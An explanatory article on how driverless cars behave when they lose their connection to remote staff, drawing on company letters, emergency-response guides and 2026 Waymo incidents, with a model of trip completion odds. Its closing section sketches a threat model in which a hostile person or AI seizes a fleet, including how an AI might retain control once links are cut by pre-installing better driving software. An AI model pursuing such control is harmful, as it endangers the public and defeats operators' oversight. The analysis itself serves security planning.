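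## How far a vehicle can drive with no link, on the evidence to December 2026

No robotaxi company appears to have published a test in which it cut a moving car's connection and recorded how far the car got. The available evidence comes from companies' letters, their guides for police and fire crews, and incidents that usually involved other failures too. This evidence suggests that most driverless cars can pull over without a link. It is much less certain whether any commercial car would continue to its destination.

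### From stopping in the lane to taking new trips

Stopping in the lane is the easiest response to a lost link. The car needs working brakes and must detect the traffic behind it well enough to slow down gradually. Apollo Go's cars stopped this way in Wuhan, probably after losing contact with Baidu's servers. Waymo's cars also stopped in the road during the San Francisco blackout, some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025). But most of those cars seem to have been connected and waiting for an answer, so they are weak evidence of what a disconnected car does.

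A lost link also makes a stopped car harder to remove. In its *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), Waymo asks emergency crews to contact its staff before driving a car, because the staff have to authorise manual control. Crews who can't reach anyone may move the car by other means, but this will probably damage its sensors. A Zoox vehicle has no steering wheel, and only Zoox's remote operators or a support team at the scene can switch off its autonomous mode, according to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025).

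Pulling over takes more skill, because the car has to know where it is on its stored map, find a space where it may stop, and cross any lanes in between without hitting anyone. The car can do all of this on board. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that a car which loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) states that a car with connectivity trouble flashes its hazard lights at about twice the usual speed and "attempts to pull over at the nearest safe stopping location". The Autopian found the same rule in the guide for the Cybercab, a newer Tesla robotaxi.

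Tesla promises only that a disconnected car will try to find a safe place to stop. The company warns police that a car they are pulling over may need some time to find one after reaching the rightmost lane. A disconnected car on a freeway would have the same difficulty.

Waymo also told Markey that its cars pull over after a collision whether or not remote staff have confirmed the crash. The Cruise crash of October 2023 showed why it matters how long a car stands still before pulling over. Without a link, remote staff could not alert the car to a person underneath.

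To finish its current trip without a link, a car needs the destination and a map to plan the route, both normally on board once the trip has begun. It won't receive news of recent closures, so it has to reroute when it meets one. On arrival, it must let the passenger out and save the payment details for later. GM described a partial version of this ability for the Cruise Origin, which was to keep driving without a link up to a secret threshold unless it needed help.

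Waymo told Smart Cities Dive that its cars completed most of the trips under way at the time of the December blackout before pulling over or returning to depots. This is encouraging evidence that they can drive where traffic lights are out. It is weak evidence about driving without a link, because many of the cars could still reach remote staff and some got answers.

Tunnels and coverage gaps could provide better evidence. At 30 miles per hour, a car takes about 37 seconds to drive through a 500-metre tunnel. If the tunnel has no mobile signal and the car stops as soon as the link drops, it will block the road. An operator can avoid this by letting its cars drive disconnected for a period or by routing them around the tunnel. Many tunnels also have their own mobile antennas, so a passenger who rides smoothly through one can't tell whether the car drove without a link. None of the seven companies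 mentioned tunnels to Markey or stated how long a car may drive without a signal.

Returning to a depot requires a stored location and enough charge to get there. Tesla's cars already have a standing instruction to drive to a charging station or car park while they wait for a new booking, and to charge before accepting another ride if the battery is low. A disconnected car could follow the same instruction, but Tesla's rule is that it pulls over.

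Parking space is one practical obstacle. If a hundred cars return to a car park with room for forty and no server coordinates them, most will queue in the street. Waymo brought its cars back in waves during the blackout, but it could still send them instructions.

Charging might also leave a disconnected car unable to drive itself again. Tesla lists charging among the events that disable autonomous mode, and says a disabled car cannot drive itself until a company representative has reviewed the incident and restarted it. But Tesla may have meant the restart rule only for crashes and police stops, since checking every car after every charge would be laborious.

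Without a link, driving to a new destination would not be much harder for the driving system than finishing a trip. A passenger could enter an address on the car's screen, much as the DARPA finalists loaded their checkpoints from a file. The car would have to check that the address was in its permitted area and that it had enough charge. None of the seven companies told Markey that its cars accept trips this way. Tesla's remote staff can change a car's destination, but only over a connection. The main obstacle is probably commercial, because few operators would want a car to keep picking up passengers when they can't locate it.

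### What the companies promise when contact fails

The table lists what each company says its vehicles do when they lose contact. The entries come from the letters to Markey, except Tesla's, which comes from its guide for emergency crews.

| Company | Stated response | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | A safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if staff do not respond | Whether the truck later resumes by itself |
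| May Mobility | None given | Whether the vehicle stops or drives on |
| Motional | A minimal risk manoeuvre if the link drops while staff are helping | How long a gap has to last |
| Nuro | A "safe state" after a total loss of connection | Whether this means the kerb or the lane |
| Tesla | An attempt to pull over at the nearest safe place | How long a gap has to last |
| Waymo | Driving on to find a suitable place to pull over | How far the car may go |
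| Zoox | Able to "fully operate" without remote staff, which includes pulling over | Whether the vehicle finishes its trip or stops |

Zoox makes the strongest claim, but that claim describes what the vehicle can do, and operators often allow less. Aurora also mentioned plans for "continued operation" during network disruptions, which could refer to the trucks or to the centre where the remote staff work.

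These answers don't prove that the cars depend on remote staff. A company may order a car to stop when it loses its connection, even if the car could keep driving, because the company wants to know where the car is and be able to talk to the passenger. Motional's wish to keep track of its fleet is a reason of this kind. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey nevertheless interprets the answers as an admission of dependence, arguing that a car must rely on timely information from remote staff if it stops until it has a stable connection again.

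The office's other objection is stronger. The companies' plans assume that a car can reach a safe stop without advice, but a car that was already asking for help when it lost the link may be unable to do so. For example, a car that stopped because it couldn't interpret the cones around it may also be unable to find a way to the kerb.

### Stopping by rule and getting stuck

A car may stop because its maker programmed it to stop without a link, or because it can't work out how to proceed. An onlooker can't tell which. The maker could change the rule with a software update so that the car drives on without a link, but this wouldn't help a car that has reached the limit of its ability. Several incidents in 2026 show where Waymo's limits lie, although in most of them nobody has reported a lost link.

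The gridlock of 4 July is the hardest incident to interpret. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in heavy traffic after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, and that crews had to tow several that had run out of charge. One resident sat in traffic for two hours. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that witnesses saw cars stand still for up to 20 minutes, and that Waymo's employees and the fire department needed several hours to clear them.

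MSUA's *Time for Waymo to Add Satellite Connectivity* says at least one observer mentioned a loss of mobile service. MSUA, a satellite industry group, thinks the size of the crowd probably overloaded the network. This is plausible, since Cruise had the same trouble near a festival in 2023, but MSUA promotes the satellite connectivity it recommends. A satellite link also would not help a car with traffic on every side. Human drivers were also stuck that night, so the jam doesn't show how many of the Waymo cars could have moved if the road had been clear.

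Battery charge limits how long a car can run, with or without a link. If a stationary car uses 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, and has a 90-kilowatt-hour battery, it could stand for 30 hours on a full charge but only three on a tenth of that. The cars whose batteries went flat had therefore probably started the evening with little charge. A car that has to get home without a link needs enough charge for delays as well as for the distance.

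At least two Waymo cars also drove over lit fireworks that evening and caught fire. Nobody was hurt. A person watching the road would probably have waited, but the cars' software apparently did not treat the fireworks as a reason to stop.

The flooding of 18 November is a clearer example of limited ability. Water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in an online registry of incidents, lists a second disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and states that Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm and paused the service at about 11 a.m. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026)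 attributes traffic jams to several cars that could not get through flooded streets.

Water is difficult because a car's cameras and lidar mainly detect the water's surface, while the danger depends on its depth. In May, Waymo had recalled 3,791 driving systems for the opposite error, in which a car might slow down and then drive into standing water on a faster road (NHTSA, 2026). Making the software more cautious reduces the risk that a car will lose control but makes it more likely to block the street, so the car needs a better estimate of the depth.

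Other operators exclude floods from their cars' operating conditions. Zoox rules out heavy rain, flooded roads and roads hidden by large puddles. Tesla stops accepting rides when it expects extreme weather, and a car caught in it should pull over and park. Waymo's 2025 guide, by contrast, listed all rain among the conditions its cars could handle. The company paused its San Francisco service on 23 November before heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

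Waymo's two recalls of its 4,488 vehicles in November concerned a different weakness, in which cars moved when they should have stopped or stayed out. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, all without injuries. In another case, police were running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave across freeway lanes to slow traffic. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

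The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers used hand signals to hold them back. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that these failures all happened because driving is partly a social activity, and an officer who takes over an intersection replaces the normal rules with improvised ones. The software also has to decide what to do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving isn't an officer.

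Waymo had fixed one of the two faults before it filed the recalls. Its remedy so far for the other fault, which involves closed freeway lanes, is to keep the cars off freeways. This new design rule covers a gap in the cars' ability, but it also reduces the number of places they can reach, with or without a link.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the cars asked for help before they entered a closed lane or ignored an officer, so a count of help requests would miss them. These failures also show that a car that keeps moving without a link may be making a mistake.

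### The chance of finishing a trip without help

How far a car can drive with no link depends on how often it needs a person's help to continue safely. Suppose it drives m miles on average between situations that require such help. Over a very short distance d, the chance of meeting one is about d/m, so the chance of avoiding one is about 1 − d/m. If the situations are independent and equally likely on every mile, multiplying these chances along a trip of L miles gives e^(−L/m), where e is about 2.718. This is the chance that the car completes the trip without needing a person.

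| Average miles between indispensable help (m) | 3-mile trip without help | 10-mile trip without help | 100 miles without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 13.5% | almost 0% |
| 20 | 86% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

The difference between 90 and 99 per cent is large for a city, though it may not sound dramatic for a single passenger. If 1,000 cars lose their links and each has 10 miles to drive to a depot, about 95 get stuck when m is 100, and about 10 when m is 1,000. When m is 5, about 865 get stuck, and the operator would do better to have all the cars pull over nearby.

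No company publishes m, the average distance a car drives between the help requests it cannot do without. It is larger than the distance between all help requests, because cars send many that they don't need. If a car opened a session every 5 miles, as some Cruise cars reportedly did in 2023, and needed only one session in 20, m would be 100 miles. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves, which suggests that most requests are unnecessary. But "vast majority" could mean 80 per cent or 99 per cent, which in this example would put m at 25 or 500 miles.

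An operator could estimate m, the average distance a car drives without help before it gets stuck, at modest cost. If a fleet drove 3,000 miles without help and no car got stuck, the operator could be about 95 per cent confident that m was at least 1,000 miles, because a fleet with an m of 1,000 would drive that far without a car getting stuck only about 5 per cent of the time. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so a 3,000-mile test would be a tiny fraction of their driving. The test would need safety drivers, typical streets and a limit on how long a car may wait before it counts as stuck. An examiner would also have to check that the cars hadn't driven on through situations they had misunderstood.

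Such an estimate would apply only to the conditions of the test. When an operator parks its cars before a storm, as Waymo did in November, it keeps some of the hardest miles out of its record. Parking them is right for safety, but it makes m look larger than it would be for a car caught in the rain.

The assumption of independence is least accurate in a disaster. After a large power cut, for example, many cars need help at the same time and may have no way to get it. In his February letter to the companies, Markey noted that weather and natural disasters can damage the link between a vehicle and its remote staff.

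An average barely shows this. Suppose m is 1,000 on 999 days and 5 on one day of disaster, with the same number of trips every day. Across the whole period, 98.9 per cent of 10-mile trips need no help, compared with 99.0 per cent without the disaster. On the day of the disaster, however, about 865 of every 1,000 cars can't complete the trip alone. Regulators would therefore need separate figures for ordinary days and for emergencies.

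The law professors Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley have called for planning that considers several problems together. According to Stanford CIS, these include lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, sudden changes in driving conditions, and city residents' dependence on driverless cars. That dependence is a reason not to park every car at the first sign of trouble.

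### An AI model in place of the remote worker

If a car gets stuck because it can't interpret a scene, an AI model might supply the missing judgement. A model on the operator's servers could answer thousands of cars at once, which would remove the queue that built up in San Francisco. But a car without a signal couldn't reach it, and a server failure like the suspected one in Wuhan might disable it too. A model in the car would work in all these cases.

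The car's computers are less powerful than a data centre's, but a stationary car can wait. If a model takes 10 seconds to interpret a row of cones, it is too slow to steer the car but would still answer a help request faster than many people. A maker could therefore use a larger, slower model for help requests than for driving.

Companies are moving towards driving without a link mainly by improving the driving software. Motional told Senator Markey that the path plans its staff review can become training data, so that a problem one car meets can improve the software for the whole fleet and reduce the need for help over time. The share of Motional's requests that involve stationary obstacles has fallen, as has Waymo's rate of requests per mile, and both fit this trend.

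General-purpose models have also begun to contribute. In December 2025 Waymo described a model, trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets camera images of rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. The chip company Nvidia has released Alpamayo, a family of driving models that reason through unusual situations step by step before choosing a path. These models address the kind of scene that now prompts a call to remote staff. But none of the seven companies told Markey that a model answers requests in place of a person, and none has published a comparison of how often models and remote workers answer correctly.

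Such a comparison would be fairly easy to make because operators keep recordings of past requests. It should include cases where the worker was wrong, such as the school-bus question in Austin, which a good model might have answered correctly.

A model trained on the same data as the driving software may misread the same scenes, so its agreement with that software adds little assurance. A remote worker's judgment is more independent. A flawed model could also give the same wrong answer to every car that reaches a flooded street, whereas a tired worker gives a wrong answer to one car.

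Even if operators replaced the people who answer cars' requests for help, passengers and emergency crews might still need to talk to someone after a crash. Those conversations need a link, but the car could at least get itself out of the road without one.

### If someone hostile controlled a fleet

A car's dependence on its links also affects how much harm an intruder could do. In a letter quoted by MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), Senator Markey warned autonomous vehicle companies that hostile actors might seize an overseas assistance centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles".

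In most fleets, remote staff can advise a car but can't steer it. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely, but only at low speed. Aurora wrote that no one, inside or outside the company, can remotely control its trucks, because it designed the system without that function. All the companies except Aurora described protections for their links, such as encryption or strict access controls. Waymo wrote that an outside audit of its remote assistance had covered cybersecurity.

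An intruder with access to remote assistance could still do damage by giving bad advice, since the Austin car followed a wrong answer. Control of the fleet server would be more serious because it could let an intruder send cars to chosen destinations or stop them all. The suspected server fault in Wuhan caused a great deal of disruption without any hostile intent.

Someone who controlled the driving software itself could remove the rule that makes a car stop when it loses its link, but this would not improve the car's driving. A car that couldn't judge the depth of a flood or interpret an officer's signals before the change still couldn't afterwards. The value of m would therefore stay the same. With an m of 100, only about 37 per cent of cars would cover 100 miles without meeting a situation they couldn't handle safely.

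This offers less protection than it may seem to, because m measures safe driving. A hostile person or AI might not care about safety, and could make the cars keep driving where they would normally wait. The gap in ability would make it difficult to bring many cars reliably to distant places, but it wouldn't prevent a car from causing harm a few streets away.

Cutting the link would stop new orders from reaching the cars, whoever was sending them. Cars with intact software would follow their usual rule for a lost link, which in most fleets is to try to pull over. Cars with altered software could keep driving to any stored destination until they got stuck, ran out of charge or somebody stopped them. Emergency crews could cut a car's power by hand, as the companies' guides explain, but they would have to reach each car first.

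An AI that took control of a fleet could direct thousands of cars at once while the links worked, because it would not be limited by staff numbers as a human operator is. Once the links failed, it would have only the software already in each car. It could overcome that software's limits only if it had installed a better driving model beforehand and the car's computers were powerful enough to run it.

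The stop rule is useful for security because an operator that suspects an intrusion can disconnect its cars and expect those with intact software to park. However, it also makes a fleet easier to paralyse by accident. Cars allowed to drive on without a link would cope better with a broken mast but would be harder to call back. A time limit would be a reasonable compromise. A disconnected car could drive for, say, ten minutes to finish a short trip or leave a fast road, and would then have to park.
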